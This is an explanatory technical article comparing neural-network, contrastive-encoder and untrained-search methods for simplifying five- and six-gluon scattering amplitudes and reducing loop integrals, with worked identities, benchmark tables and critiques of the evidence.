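The denominator has one spinor bracket for each pair of neighbours. For five gluons, of which 1 and 2 have negative helicity, one power of ⟨12⟩ cancels. This leaves the formula from the background section, ⟨12⟩³ / (⟨15⟩ ⟨23⟩ ⟨34⟩ ⟨45⟩), up to an overall sign, which does not affect probabilities.

The long versions differ because a diagram calculation involves an arbitrary choice. Each gluon enters a diagram through a polarization vector, which describes its spin state. For a gluon p with positive helicity, this can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix, apart from a constant factor:

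(first spinor of q) × (second spinor of p) / ⟨qp⟩

The spinor of q is called the *reference spinor*, and physicists can choose it. In these expressions it always belongs to one of the other gluons, because choosing p would require dividing by ⟨pp⟩, which is zero. Five gluons with four choices each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

Changing the reference spinor only adds a multiple of the gluon's momentum to its polarization. In the numerical example from the previous section, particle 3 has the spinors (1, 1) and (1, 0). If it is a gluon and the reference spinor is particle 1's (1, 0), its polarization matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). With particle 2's spinor (0, 1) instead, the rows are (0, 0) and (−1, 0). The difference has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), which is the momentum matrix of particle 3.

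*Scattering Amplitudes* (2013) explains that such a shift leaves the amplitude unchanged. If a gluon's momentum replaces its polarization vector, the diagrams add up to zero. But individual diagrams do change, so a calculation has to use the same reference for a given gluon in every diagram.

The choice of reference spinors greatly affects the length of the expression. The product of two positive-helicity polarization vectors is proportional to the bracket of their reference spinors, so it vanishes if both gluons use the same one. According to *A brief introduction to modern amplitude methods* (2013), a good choice can make many diagrams vanish. Many terms are left after a poor choice, with brackets such as ⟨24⟩ and ⟨35⟩ in their denominators. These brackets don't appear in the Parke-Taylor formula and cancel only when all the terms are combined.

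### Too long for the network

The five-particle network accepts at most 25 terms, and by Fei and Liu's count only 47 of the 1,024 expressions are that short. (Elsewhere Shih gives the limit as ten. The two figures are compatible if the network can read 25 terms but rewrite only ten of them individually.)

A larger input alone might not have solved the problem, because the network trained on scrambles of at most three moves, which produce fairly short expressions. In Cheung and colleagues' training data, made in much the same way, five-particle expressions had no more than about 20 terms, and only 15% had more than ten. So Shih had to break the long expressions into pieces that resembled the training data.

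### Finding terms that belong together

Cheung and colleagues had already built a tool for this. One of their examples shows what it has to do. Apart from an overall factor, its numerator is

−⟨12⟩²[12][15] − ⟨13⟩⟨24⟩[13][45] + ⟨13⟩⟨24⟩[14][35] − ⟨13⟩⟨24⟩[15][34]

The last three terms add up to zero by the Schouten identity, leaving the Parke-Taylor term with a minus sign. The right group is easy to spot among four terms, but there are 1.3 million ways to pick three terms from 200.

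The tool is a second transformer, called an encoder, which turns each term into a vector z. Its training is designed to make the vectors of two terms point in similar directions if the terms occur in the same identity. The measure is *cosine similarity*,

s(z₁, z₂) = z₁·z₂ / (|z₁| |z₂|)

which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

To make the training data, Cheung and colleagues took expressions that were one scrambling move away from a single term or a constant. They put the long and short forms over a common denominator, reversed the sign of the short one, and collected all the numerator terms. This gave a set of terms, usually two to six, that add up to zero. They made 1.15 million such sets for five particles.

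The encoder learned by *contrastive learning*, which pulls the vectors of related items together and pushes the others apart. For a term i and a partner p from the same set, the loss is

L = −log [exp(s(zᵢ, zₚ)/τ) / Σₐ exp(s(zᵢ, zₐ)/τ)]

where a runs over all the other terms in the training batch and τ = 0.15. Suppose that a term has one partner and ten unrelated terms in the batch, and that its similarity to each unrelated term is 0.3. If its similarity to the partner is 0.5, the loss is about 1.29. If training raises that to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.17.

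When Cheung and colleagues filled the batches with unrelated terms at random, the encoder learned to group terms that depended on each particle's spin in the same way, whether or not an identity connected them. This would have been useless for a real amplitude, where all the terms have the same spin dependence, so they put many sets with matching spin dependence into the same batch.

After training, five-particle terms one identity apart had an average similarity of 0.90, excluding shared brackets from the comparison. Terms four identities apart averaged 0.35, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. High similarity therefore suggests that terms will combine, though some groups of similar terms will not.

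### The greedy phase

Shih used this encoder as Cheung and colleagues had trained it, but replaced their one-shot simplifier with the policy network. The first phase works like this:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of terms, ignoring their numerical coefficients.
2. Take one term and group it with the terms most similar to it, up to 25 terms in all. Only terms above a similarity threshold qualify.
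3. Factor out any brackets that the whole group shares.
4. Apply the network's chosen action once, and keep the result only if it has fewer terms.
5. Multiply the shared brackets back in and add the result to the rest of the expression.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the next term. At the end of the pass, cancel common factors and start again with new similarities.

In the example above, the last three terms would make a suitable group. Factoring out ⟨13⟩⟨24⟩ leaves −[13][45] + [14][35] − [15][34]. Replacing [14] with ([13][45] + [15][34])/[35] makes these terms cancel, so the program replaces the group with zero, leaving only the first term. Working on one group at a time doesn't change the expression's value, because the terms of a sum can be added in any order.

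The threshold starts at 0.6 and drops to 0.5 and then 0.4 in later passes. The strict early threshold favours groups that are likely to simplify, and the looser ones bring in more distant terms once the expression is shorter. The program makes up to 100 passes and checks the expression numerically after each.

Shih ran this on a sample of 103 expressions. The average length fell from 90 terms to about 32, and 17 of the expressions, including one that started with 146 terms, shrank to the Parke-Taylor term.

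The other 86 got stuck, and the acceptance rule is a likely reason. Every accepted action has to reduce the number of terms, so this phase can't temporarily add terms, as the network learns to do from reversed scrambles. Cheung and colleagues had noticed a similar weakness in their method, which could stall on expressions that needed to grow before they could shrink. They suggested a tree search as a possible remedy.

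### The beam search

For the 86 unfinished expressions, Shih used a beam search that keeps 20 candidates. It ranks them by number of terms and breaks ties by number of brackets.

At each step, the program forms groups within every candidate, starting from each term in turn and applying all three thresholds. A 32-term candidate can have up to 32 × 3 = 96 different groups. The network picks one action for each group, and each action produces a new candidate. Twenty candidates of that length could produce 1,920 new ones, of which the program keeps 20. Shih spread the work over a computing cluster.

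To avoid revisiting expressions, the program stores a short code, or *hash*, computed from each one it has visited, and rejects any expression whose hash it has already stored. It also considers the current 20 candidates when choosing those for the next round, so the search can't lose its best expression. If a candidate survives, the program tries only new actions on it.

Keeping the old candidates also limits how much an expression can grow. Once all 20 places are full, a new expression has to outrank a current candidate to enter the beam. It can be longer than the expression it came from, but not longer than the longest candidate already in the beam.

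The search fails if neither the lowest term count nor the lowest bracket count has improved for 20 steps in a row, or if it reaches a limit of 200 to 300 steps. All 86 expressions reached the Parke-Taylor term before that happened. The hardest was number 990, which started with 178 terms and took 98 steps. Its solution may have fewer than 98 moves in this phase, because a candidate can survive a step unchanged.

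### The sample of 103

Together the two phases solved all 103 expressions in the sample, which consisted of every tenth one from number 0 to number 1020. The numbering seems to follow length. Fei and Liu report that 937 of the expressions have at most 150 terms, and number 935 has exactly 150. Number 990, with 178 terms, also falls where it should, and the longest expression comes last. If the whole list is in order of length, the sample looked like this:

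| Terms | All expressions | In the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 | 47 | 5 |
| 26–50 | 138 | 14 |
| 51–100 | 451 | 45 |
| 101–150 | 301 | 30 |
| 151–200 | 81 | 8 |
| 201–228 | 6 | 1 |

Taking every tenth expression would then give a fair sample of the lengths. But the 228-term expression is number 1023, so it was not in the sample, even though Shih reports in his conclusion a 100% success rate on amplitudes "with up to 228 terms."

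A perfect score on 103 expressions also doesn't rule out failures among the other 921. If the sample were random, the score would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, or roughly 30 of the 1,024. All 1,024 can be simplified with these identities, since Fei and Liu's untrained search later solved every one.

### How much of the success is due to the network?

Shih compares the result with Cheung and colleagues' method, which combined the same kind of grouping with their one-shot simplifier. Their method fully simplified 97% of five-particle amplitudes with fewer than 50 terms, but fewer than half of those with more than 100. Shih read these success rates off their published graph and did not rerun their method on the 103 expressions. The gap on long expressions is too wide for small errors in reading the graph to affect the comparison.

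The cause of the gap is less clear, because Shih's method has a beam search and the earlier one did not. Shih's greedy phase, which doesn't use the beam search, solved only 17 of 103 expressions, or 17%. The earlier method must have done better than that overall. Expressions with up to 50 terms make up 18% of the full set, so a 97% success rate on those alone would roughly match the greedy phase, and the earlier method also solved many longer ones.

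One reason may be that the one-shot simplifier could replace a group with a form several moves away, while the policy network had to shorten it in a single move. Cheung and colleagues also ran their method with several threshold settings and kept the best result. The policy network did better on short scrambles, but it did not do better on long amplitudes until Shih added the search.

The greedy phase is still the best evidence that what the network learned from random scrambles transfers to real diagrams. The network chooses an action for each group, and these choices removed almost two thirds of the terms on average. But the grouping made the task easier by providing short pieces that were likely to simplify, much like the training examples.

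The beam search results are weaker evidence of the network's ability, because the search tries so many groups and actions that even mediocre choices might eventually succeed. Shih did not run the same search with random actions, or with the action that shortens each group the most. Either test would have helped to separate the network's contribution from the search's. A run with randomly chosen groups would have helped to isolate the encoder's contribution.

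### A test with a known answer

The program doesn't use the Parke-Taylor formula to choose or rank its moves, but the formula gives the known answer, so it's easy to tell when the program has succeeded. This check wouldn't be available for an unfamiliar amplitude.

Five-gluon amplitudes are also unusually favourable for simplification. According to Cheung and colleagues, all four- and five-gluon amplitudes without loops are of the Parke-Taylor type, so each reduces to a single term. With six or more gluons, some amplitudes have no one-term form.

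Cheung and colleagues tried their method on amplitudes that, as far as they knew, had no published short form. For a process with three scalars (particles without spin) and two gravitons, it reduced 298 terms to two in about 30 minutes. For four scalars and one graviton, it reduced 29 terms to three. In Shih's paper, all the results on real amplitudes concern a formula that was already known.

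## An untrained search that solves the same amplitude tests

Shih's amplitude tests had no untrained baseline until Fei and Liu provided one in November 2026. Their program uses the same versions of the same identities as Shih's, but no neural network or training data.

### How the search works

The program runs a best-first search, which repeats five steps:

1. **List every legal move.** As in Shih's method, a move rewrites one bracket using one version of an identity, but only in the numerator.
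2. **Make each move and tidy the result.** The program multiplies out the numerator, merges like terms, and cancels brackets that the numerator shares with the denominator.
3. **Score each result.** The score is the number of brackets in the numerator, with the number of terms as a tie-breaker. Lower is better.
4. **Add the results to a waiting list,** leaving out any expression that the search has already reached.
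5. **Take the best-scoring expression off the list** and start again from step 1.

If there is a target, the search stops when it finds an expression at least as simple as the target. Otherwise it runs until its budget runs out and returns the best expression it has seen. The standard budget is 60,000 moves, including moves the program tries that aren't on the final route. The program also records which move produced each expression, so the answer comes with a full derivation.

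The bracket count in step 3 needs some care. Take the numerator

⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⟨34⟩ + ⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⟨45⟩

The *raw count* is 6, three brackets in each term. Both terms contain ⟨12⟩⟨23⟩, which a physicist would write once, in front of (⟨34⟩ + ⟨45⟩). The *factored count* is the number of brackets in that form, which is 4. Fei and Liu use the factored count to rank expressions and the raw count to decide whether an answer matches its target.

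A move that makes the expression longer gets a poor score, but its result stays on the waiting list. In an example with invented counts, Fei and Liu start the search at 35 brackets. One branch gets down to 12 and another to 21, but the next expressions on those branches have 45 and 42. The search then expands the best expression still waiting, which has 40 brackets, more than it started with. This leads to 18 brackets and then to 3.

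The score doesn't depend on the number of moves used to reach an expression, so the search doesn't favor short routes. Some of its derivations are probably longer than necessary.

The program can also handle denominators that contain sums, such as ⟨26⟩[65] + ⟨21⟩[15], which often appear in amplitudes with six or more particles. It leaves the sum unchanged until the whole numerator is divisible by it, then cancels it. In one constructed example with 12 terms and 60 numerator brackets, two moves were enough to produce a matching factor and reduce the expression to ⟨34⟩. Shih's networks can't represent such a sum because they encode each term as a list of single brackets.

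### Checking answers with remainders

Every move applies a valid identity, so the answer should equal the input unless the program has a bug. To catch bugs, Fei and Liu put random numbers into both expressions and compare the values, as Cheung and colleagues had done with decimals. Fei and Liu avoid rounding by working in a *finite field*. They choose a prime number p and keep only the remainder after dividing by p. Addition, subtraction and multiplication work as usual, and so does division by anything except zero. Modulo 7, for example, 1/3 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1.

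Suppose a program used the Schouten identity with a wrong sign:

⟨12⟩⟨34⟩ − ⟨14⟩⟨23⟩ = ⟨13⟩⟨24⟩

With the spinors from the section on short amplitudes, the left side is 3 and the right side is −1. Modulo 7 these are 3 and 6, so the check detects the error, but modulo 2 they are both 1, so the check misses it. Such false matches are rare when the prime is large.

Fei and Liu use two primes, 2³¹ − 1 and 2³¹ − 19, each a little over 2 billion. The random numbers must also satisfy momentum conservation, or correct moves would look wrong. The program therefore picks most of the spinor components at random and solves linear equations for the rest. It then writes the two expressions as fractions N₁/D₁ and N₂/D₂ and tests whether

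N₁D₂ ≡ N₂D₁ (mod p)

Two expressions pass if this holds at 16 random points for each prime.

The Schwartz-Zippel lemma bounds the chance of a false match. If two expressions differ, N₁D₂ − N₂D₁ is a nonzero polynomial. A nonzero polynomial of degree d is zero at a random point with probability at most d/p. For degree 1,000, that is about one in 2 million, so the probability that all 32 points agree by accident is below 10⁻²⁰⁰. The exact bound is slightly larger because the program discards points where a denominator is zero. Using two primes also helps in the unlikely case that every coefficient of the difference is a multiple of one of them.

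Fei and Liu also applied the check to every step of the search's derivations on the public test sets and on a larger set of their own, and every step passed.

### Results on the public test sets

Fei and Liu ran the search and Shih's released networks, which they label "SFT", on one processor core each:

| Particles | Expressions | Search: solved | Search: average time | Shih's model: solved | Shih's model: average time |
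|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,020 | 100% | 0.021 s | 99.90% | 1.56 s |
| 5 | 10,270 | 100% | 0.088 s | 99.63% | 3.77 s |
| 6 | 9,934 | 100% | 0.317 s | 99.39% | 6.56 s |

The difference in success rate is small, since Shih's model left only 109 of 30,224 expressions unsolved. The difference in time is larger, as the search was about 74 times as fast as the model for four particles, 43 times for five and 21 times for six.

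Failed expressions account for some of this gap. The published averages imply that Shih's model spent about four minutes on each one. Without them, its averages drop to 1.31, 2.83 and 5.14 seconds. The rest of the gap probably comes more from differences between the two programs than between the two methods. A network with 165,000 parameters takes very little time to run, and a short scramble needs only a few steps, so most of the time must go into rewriting expressions. Faster algebra code could make Shih's method much quicker.

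The two papers also score answers differently. Shih counts the brackets in the numerator and the denominator, while Fei and Liu count only those in the numerator. Many moves divide by a bracket and so can lengthen the denominator, which Fei and Liu's measure doesn't penalize. They don't report how the search would do by Shih's count, but the denominator never grew in the 32 five-particle cases where the search found fewer numerator brackets than the target.

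Those 32 cases also show how loose some of the targets are. One target has the numerator

⟨15⟩⟨34⟩[12] + ⟨34⟩⟨35⟩[23] − ⟨34⟩⟨45⟩[24]

By momentum conservation, the first and last terms sum to the middle term, so the numerator is 2⟨34⟩⟨35⟩[23]. Another three-term target equals zero.

### Larger expressions

Fei and Liu also ran the search on the 21,600 larger expressions with which they tested Shih's networks. They scrambled each target with 15, 20, 25 or 30 moves and rejected any move that took the raw bracket count above a limit, which they varied from 60 to 250.

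Within the standard budget of 60,000 moves, the search solved at least 93.7% of the expressions in each of the 72 groups of 300, and every expression in 46 of those groups. With larger budgets, it solved all but one of the 21,600 expressions. The exception was a four-particle expression with a target of 36 raw brackets, and the search was still at 44 after 4 billion moves. A variant that ranks expressions by raw count instead of factored count got it down to 33 brackets in 11 million moves. With larger budgets, that variant solves the entire set.

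At the highest limit, Shih's networks solved between 58% and 79%, depending on the number of particles and the scramble depth. Here are the four-particle results for both methods, averaged over the four depths:

| Bracket limit | Inputs that fit Shih's network | Solved by Shih's network | Solved by the search in 60,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 87% | 98.6% | 100% |
| 90 | 74% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
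| 120 | 53% | 94.9% | 99.8% |
| 150 | 33% | 88.3% | 99.6% |
| 200 | 14% | 77.7% | 99.8% |
| 250 | 9% | 64.8% | 99.7% |

The fixed input size of Shih's network accounts for part of its decline, but the network also solved many expressions that didn't fit. At the highest limit, it solved 65% of the expressions, although only 9% fit. Losing part of the input evidently makes the task harder but not impossible.

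Shih's networks learned from scrambles of one to three moves, and nobody has retrained them on longer ones or given them more capacity. The comparison therefore shows that the published networks don't extend well to long expressions, but it doesn't rule out that another network of this kind could.

The search also needs more moves as expressions grow. For six particles, the median number of moves it tried rose from about 3,500 at the lowest limit to 28,500 at the highest. If it had been allowed only 10,000 moves, its six-particle success rate would have fallen from 97% to 2%. Scramble depth hardly mattered, as with Shih's networks. Going from 15 to 30 scrambling moves changed the median number of moves tried by less than 20%, perhaps because the size limit keeps later scrambling moves from making an expression much worse than the first 15 did.

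In one six-particle example, a scramble of 30 moves had turned a target with a single numerator bracket into an expression with 23 terms and 115 brackets. The search recovered the target in 13 moves, after trying 31,108 moves. Shih's network stopped at 102 brackets. The highest-scoring of 20 guesses from Cheung and colleagues' model had only four brackets, but none of the 20 was equal to the input.

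### The five-gluon expressions

Fei and Liu gave the search 4 million moves for each Feynman-diagram expression and no target to stop at. It reduced all 1,024 expressions to the Parke-Taylor formula, taking a median of about 96,000 moves. Shih had tried only a sample of 103. The untrained search also needs no grouping step, because it can handle any number of terms.

They describe three expressions in detail:

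| Expression | Terms | Moves in the derivation | Moves tried | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1023, the longest | 228 | 18 | 131,000 | 49 s |
| 990, Shih's hardest | 178 | 34 | 283,000 | 74 s |
| 935, the search's hardest | 150 | 108 | 3.11 million | 400 s |

Number 990 is the only one of the three that both papers report on. Shih's program took 98 steps of beam search, which aren't comparable with the 34 moves in the table because each step tried many actions on several candidates. Shih doesn't give a running time, but his program ran on a cluster, while the untrained search took a little over a minute on one core, or 12 seconds using 24 threads.

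Length was a poor guide to difficulty. Expression 935 is a third shorter than expression 1023 but needed 24 times as many moves. Even among expressions of similar length, the number of moves varied by factors of 7 to 54.

For number 1023, every one of the 18 moves reduced the raw bracket count, and the first cut it from 2,736 to 1,375. All 13 moves in the six-particle example above also reduced the count. Much of the earlier work was motivated by the problem that an expression may have to grow before it can shrink, but neither of these expressions had to grow. In both cases, it was enough to try every move and see which ones shortened the expression.

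This may also explain why the search works so well on amplitudes. A 228-term expression with 12 brackets per term allows up to about 52,000 moves, so the first expansion alone could account for a large part of the 131,000 moves the search tried, and the search probably pursued few unhelpful ones.

### Where the search runs into trouble

The waiting list is the main practical weakness. Each expansion can add thousands of expressions, and in the run of 4 billion moves the list came to take up a lot of memory. Fei and Liu suggest moving it to disk, which would be slower, or limiting its length, which could discard the expression that leads to the answer.

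Like Shih's method, the search cannot detect when it has reached the shortest form. The runs timed in the table stopped when they reached the three numerator brackets of the known answer. With an unfamiliar amplitude, a physicist would have to let the search run to its limit of 4 million moves, which would take nearly nine minutes on one core at the rate of the run on number 935. Even then, the result might not be the shortest form.

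Fei and Liu did not test the search systematically beyond six particles. The formulas that give 32 identity versions per bracket for six particles give 54 for seven and 93 for eight, and there are also more brackets to rewrite. In a preliminary test on a six-gluon amplitude of the next-simplest type after Parke-Taylor, the search reduced the numerator from 126 terms to 32 but left the denominator unchanged. The result is still far longer than the one-line answers of the five-gluon test.

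### Would the same search work on dilogarithms?

No one appears to have published a comparable search on Shih's dilogarithm test. The 91% result from 2022 comes from an easier test and a more restricted search, so it is weak evidence of what an untrained program could do.

A direct copy of the amplitude search might struggle with dilogarithm sums. Most moves change the number of brackets in an amplitude, so the search can use that number as a guide. The only comparable measure for a dilogarithm sum is its number of terms, which reflection and inversion change only when terms cancel. A sum of 11 unrelated terms has 6¹¹ (about 360 million) versions of the same length, and the search could reach its limit while still moving among them.

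The program could avoid this simply by treating the six arguments that reflection and inversion connect as one and always writing the same one of them. Duplication would then be the only move left, with three distinct versions per term. The three-term sum from the background section would vanish after a single duplication, because the terms that now need reflecting would already match.

With this change, the test looks solvable by a shallow search. Only about a third of the scrambling moves are duplications, so a ten-move scramble contains three or four on average. For a sum of 11 terms, there are about 46,000 sequences of three duplications, and an ordinary computer could try them all. Some sums would need more than three, and merged terms could complicate others. But until somebody tries this search, the near-perfect score of Shih's dilogarithm network is not good evidence that the task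 needs a network.

### What a trained network could still add

Shih does not appear to have published a response to the November result. Fei and Liu thank him for conversations and for helping to provide the five-gluon expressions. In slides from August, before their paper, Shih presented training on reversed scrambles as an improvement over reinforcement learning and sequence-to-sequence models. Neither comparison is evidence against an untrained search, which needs no training feedback and, like his method, applies only valid identities.

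The case for training a network to simplify short massless amplitudes is now weak. The untrained search solves more expressions in less time and accepts inputs of any length. It handles four, five and six particles with one program, whereas Shih trained three networks. A physicist who wants a different kind of answer can change the score without retraining anything.

A network could still save a great deal of work, however. The search tried about 2,400 moves for every one it kept in the six-particle example, and about 29,000 for number 935. A perfect guide would have needed only the moves in the derivation. The saving could come from two places:

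- **Fewer expansions.** Fei and Liu suggest that a trained model could rank the expressions on the waiting list, so that the search expands fewer of them. This is closer to DeepCubeA, which estimates how far a cube is from solved, than to Shih's policy network.
- **Fewer moves per expansion.** A policy network like Shih's could pick out the most promising moves on each expression, and the search would try only those. One pass through a small network costs little compared with thousands of trial rewrites. The risk is that the right move doesn't make the shortlist.

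The results from the two bracket counts suggest that better ranking could help a lot. On one four-particle expression, the search needed 29 million moves when it ranked by factored count and 4,738 when it ranked by raw count. But the raw count is also simple and needs no training. Running both versions at once would guard against a poor ranking with little extra computation, and a network would be worth using only if it beat that combination.

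Neither paper tests a search guided by a network's rankings. An informative experiment would run the search with and without those rankings, on the same budget, using expressions where the plain search is slow. The public test sets are no longer suitable because only speed is left to improve.

The argument for a network is stronger when trying every move would take too much computation, or when there is no good score to guide the search. Shih's networks had a harder task than the search, because they had to pick a move without seeing the result of every alternative. For amplitudes of this size, trying every alternative takes so little computation that this extra skill isn't needed.

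### Searching for programs instead of formulas

Gu and Krippendorf (2026), in *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs*, use a trained model for a task where no one could list all the possible moves. They look for better programs for calculating amplitudes, rather than shorter formulas. A coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, rewrites an existing program. A separate evaluator, which the agent can't edit, rejects the new version if its numbers are wrong and otherwise scores it. High-scoring programs become starting points for later rewrites.

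They ran three searches, each with a different score:

- **Speed as gluons are added.** The agent replaced a slow recursive method with a reorganized version of a known formula for amplitudes whose negative-helicity gluons are all next to each other. The new program was about 800 times as fast on average.
- **Less cancellation between terms.** This is the closest to simplification. For some six- and seven-gluon amplitudes, the agent replaced 8 to 13 terms with two or three larger ones, which removed some of the artificial singularities that cancel only in the full sum.
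- **Less arithmetic.** Across 20 particle processes, the total number of operations fell from 195 million to 4.1 million. Running time improved less, by a factor of 5.9.

The starting programs were correct but deliberately simple, so the large speedups partly reflect a slow baseline. For six gluons, the best program from the third search was still 13.7 times slower than compiled code from MadGraph, a standard tool for simulating collisions. It was 277 times as fast as a routine in Sherpa, another such tool, but that comparison used an exact sum, which Sherpa can normally estimate by sampling.

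Gu and Krippendorf say that the mathematical methods were already known and that the model's training data may have included them. The agent's contribution was choosing and combining them without a finished program to copy. The three searches took 115 submitted programs, about eight hours of agent time and the equivalent of $112 in usage fees.

Like Fei and Liu, they use a fixed numerical score to decide which candidates to keep. But an agent can make changes that no list of identities contains, and those changes can be wrong. The numerical check is therefore essential here, whereas in Fei and Liu's search it only guards against bugs.

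## Extending the method to loop integrals

The Parke-Taylor amplitudes come from diagrams without closed loops. More precise predictions need diagrams with loops, and each loop adds an integral over a momentum that the incoming and outgoing particles leave undetermined. A single calculation can involve thousands of these integrals. Most are combinations of a few *master integrals*, so physicists need to evaluate only the masters, but they must first find the combinations. This step, called *reduction*, is often the slowest part of the calculation. Shih's April 2026 paper applies the scrambling idea to reduction with a system named SAILIR ("Self-supervised AI for Loop Integral Reduction").

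### An identity from integration by parts

The simplest loop integral has one *propagator*, the factor for a particle on an internal line of the diagram:

I(a) = ∫ dᴰk / (k² + m²)ᵃ

Here k is the loop momentum, m is the particle's mass and a is a whole number. D is the number of spacetime dimensions, which physicists leave as a variable because many loop integrals are infinite at D = 4. (They can also rewrite the time component so that k² is an ordinary squared length, as it is here.)

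The integral of a total derivative over all space is zero, so

0 = ∫ dᴰk ∂/∂k · [k / (k² + m²)ᵃ]

Differentiating k gives D / (k² + m²)ᵃ. Differentiating the denominator gives −2ak² / (k² + m²)ᵃ⁺¹. Writing k² as (k² + m²) − m² turns the whole equation into a relation between two integrals:

(D − 2a) I(a) + 2am² I(a + 1) = 0

This is an *integration-by-parts identity*. For a = 1 it gives I(2) = (2 − D) I(1) / (2m²). In one dimension, direct integration gives I(1) = π/m and I(2) = π/(2m³), which satisfy this relation. Applying the identity repeatedly reduces every integral with a higher power to I(1), the only master integral in this family. If the particle has no mass, the second term vanishes, so I(a) must be zero.

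### The Laporta algorithm

With two propagators, no single identity does the whole job. Zeng (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Metaheuristics for Feynman Integral Reduction*, works through the "bubble" integral I(a, b), whose two propagators have equal masses and powers a and b. The goal is to reduce I(1, 2) at D = 5/7, m² = 2 and an external momentum with p² = 1. Two identities generated from I(1, 1) are

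I(2, 0) − I(0, 2) + I(2, 1) − I(1, 2) = 0

−(16/7) I(1, 1) − I(0, 2) + 3I(1, 2) + 4I(2, 1) = 0

Eliminating I(2, 1) leaves

I(1, 2) = (16/49) I(1, 1) + (4/7) I(2, 0) − (3/7) I(0, 2)

The last two integrals have one propagator each, so both equal (9/28) I(1, 0) by the first identity. The final answer is (16/49) I(1, 1) + (9/196) I(1, 0).

The Laporta algorithm does the same thing on a large scale. A program chooses a range of integrals, called *seeds*, and writes down every identity generated from each one. It then ranks all the integrals by difficulty and solves the identities as simultaneous equations, eliminating the hardest integrals first. Kira, which Shih compares with SAILIR, is one of the leading implementations.

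Memory becomes a problem because nobody knows beforehand which equations the answer needs, so the program generates far too many and stores them all at once. The number of seeds also grows quickly with the powers involved. There are 286 ways to spread a total power of up to 10 over three numerator factors, and 1,771 ways for a total of up to 20. Elimination takes up still more memory, since substituting one equation into another usually lengthens it.

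The number of equations depends heavily on the choice of seeds. Von Hippel and Wilhelm (2025), in *Refining Integration-by-Parts Reduction of Feynman Integrals with Machine Learning*, count the seeds for one integral in the two-loop family that Shih later used. The crudest rule selects 14,588 seeds, Laporta's own rule 2,148, and a recent improvement only 92. Each seed supplies nine equations. At four loops, there can be too many equations even for good programs. Niu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SecRed*, describe a family for which a standard run would have to generate about 10 billion equations before eliminating anything.

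### Undoing a scramble in order of weight

SAILIR applies one identity at a time without building the full system. The March method was designed to shorten expressions, but a reduction replaces one difficult integral with a longer sum of easier ones, so Shih needed a measure of difficulty other than length.

The paper's integral family, the two-loop "triangle-box", has seven indices. The first six are the powers of its propagators. The last belongs to a factor that can appear only in the numerator, so it is zero or negative. An integral's *weight* is the pair (r, s), where r is the sum of the positive indices and s is the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The program compares r first, then s, and uses the individual indices to break ties. For example, I(1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, −3) has weight (7, 3), which is higher than (7, 2) or (6, 5).

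Integrals with the same propagators in the denominator form a *sector*. An identity generated from one sector can remove propagators but never add any, so it involves only integrals from that sector and from simpler ones, called its *subsectors*. A sector's *corner integral* is its simplest member, with every propagator to the first power and no numerator.

Each training scramble starts from the corner integral of one of 63 sectors and applies 5 to 20 random identities. In the March paper, the oracle trajectory was simply the scramble read backwards. A small invented example shows why that no longer works well. Let A, B, C and D be integrals in order of increasing weight, with A the corner integral. The scrambler applies two identities:

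1. A = C + D, which turns A into C + D.
2. D = B, which turns C + D into C + B.

Shih's program targets C, the heaviest integral in the sum, and searches the recorded identities for one that contains it. The first identity gives C = A − D, so the sum becomes A − D + B. D is now the heaviest, and the second identity, D = B, leaves A. Reading the steps backwards would instead start by replacing B, the lighter integral in the original sum, with D, which is heavier than either B or C. A network that has to remove heavy integrals would learn little from this.

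Such a step always exists, because the identities are linear. Write each one as an expression R that equals zero. The scrambled sum is then

E = M + α₁R₁ + α₂R₂ + … + αₙRₙ

where M is the starting term and each α is a nonzero number. In the example, R₁ = C + D − A and R₂ = B − D. If E contains a target other than the corner integral, the target can't have come from M, so at least one R must contain it. The program solves that R for the target and substitutes the solution everywhere. The R it used becomes zero and drops out, while M stays as it was. What remains has the same form with one identity fewer, so the argument applies again until only M is left. (In practice the program stops sooner, because it leaves subsector integrals for later.)

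The highest weight can rise along the way, as it did from C to D, because heavy integrals that cancelled in the scrambled sum reappear when the program uses one identity without its partner. The training data can therefore contain steps that temporarily raise the highest weight.

The proof applies only to the training data. When the network tries to reduce a new integral, it has no list of recorded identities to search, and it is not guaranteed to find a reduction.

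### Scoring a list that keeps changing

An action now consists of one of nine identity templates and a seed of seven indices. Even with only ten possible values per index, there would be 90 million actions. Usually only 10 to 100 are valid for a given target, since the identity has to contain the target and must not bring in unrelated sectors.

The valid list also depends on which integrals the program has already solved for. The program substitutes each solution into every later identity, which may introduce the target into an identity that originally lacked it. The state therefore has to include the earlier solutions as well as the current sum.

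SAILIR's network takes the actions as inputs, so it can handle any number of them. One transformer encodes the terms of the sum and another encodes the earlier solutions. A separate encoder turns each action into 256 numbers. The network then applies the same attention formula as the March networks, but takes the queries from the actions and the keys and values from the terms. Each action's encoding can then include information about the terms the action would affect. A final stage combines the result with a summary of the whole state and produces one score per action.

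The network's design, called a *poly-encoder*, comes from work on ranking possible responses and documents. The network has about 7.7 million parameters, some 47 times as many as the March networks. It was trained on about 1.06 million examples, and on held-out examples it ranked the recorded action in its top five about 99% of the time.

### Independent workers and a shared store

The training examples start from sums of many terms, but a real reduction starts from a single heavy integral. Shih found that because of this difference, the network could not complete a reduction in one run, and that greedy choices were not good enough either. SAILIR therefore splits the reduction into small jobs.

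Each job, or *worker*, runs a beam search on one integral, keeping the 20 best candidates by highest weight and the 20 best by total weight. The worker stops once it has rewritten its integral using only lower-weight integrals from the same sector, subsector integrals of any weight, and masters. A central program stores the result and starts new workers for the integrals in it. Every stage lowers the weight or removes a propagator, so the process must end if each worker succeeds.

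Different routes often lead to the same integral, so the central program could reuse a stored result in 60% to 75% of cases. A worker starts with no earlier solutions and discards its own when it finishes, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of integrals already solved.

### A reduction in three steps

Shih traces one worker on I(1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, −3), which has weight (7, 3). SAILIR stores coefficients as remainders modulo 1009, but they are easier to follow when written as small negative numbers, such as −18 instead of 991.

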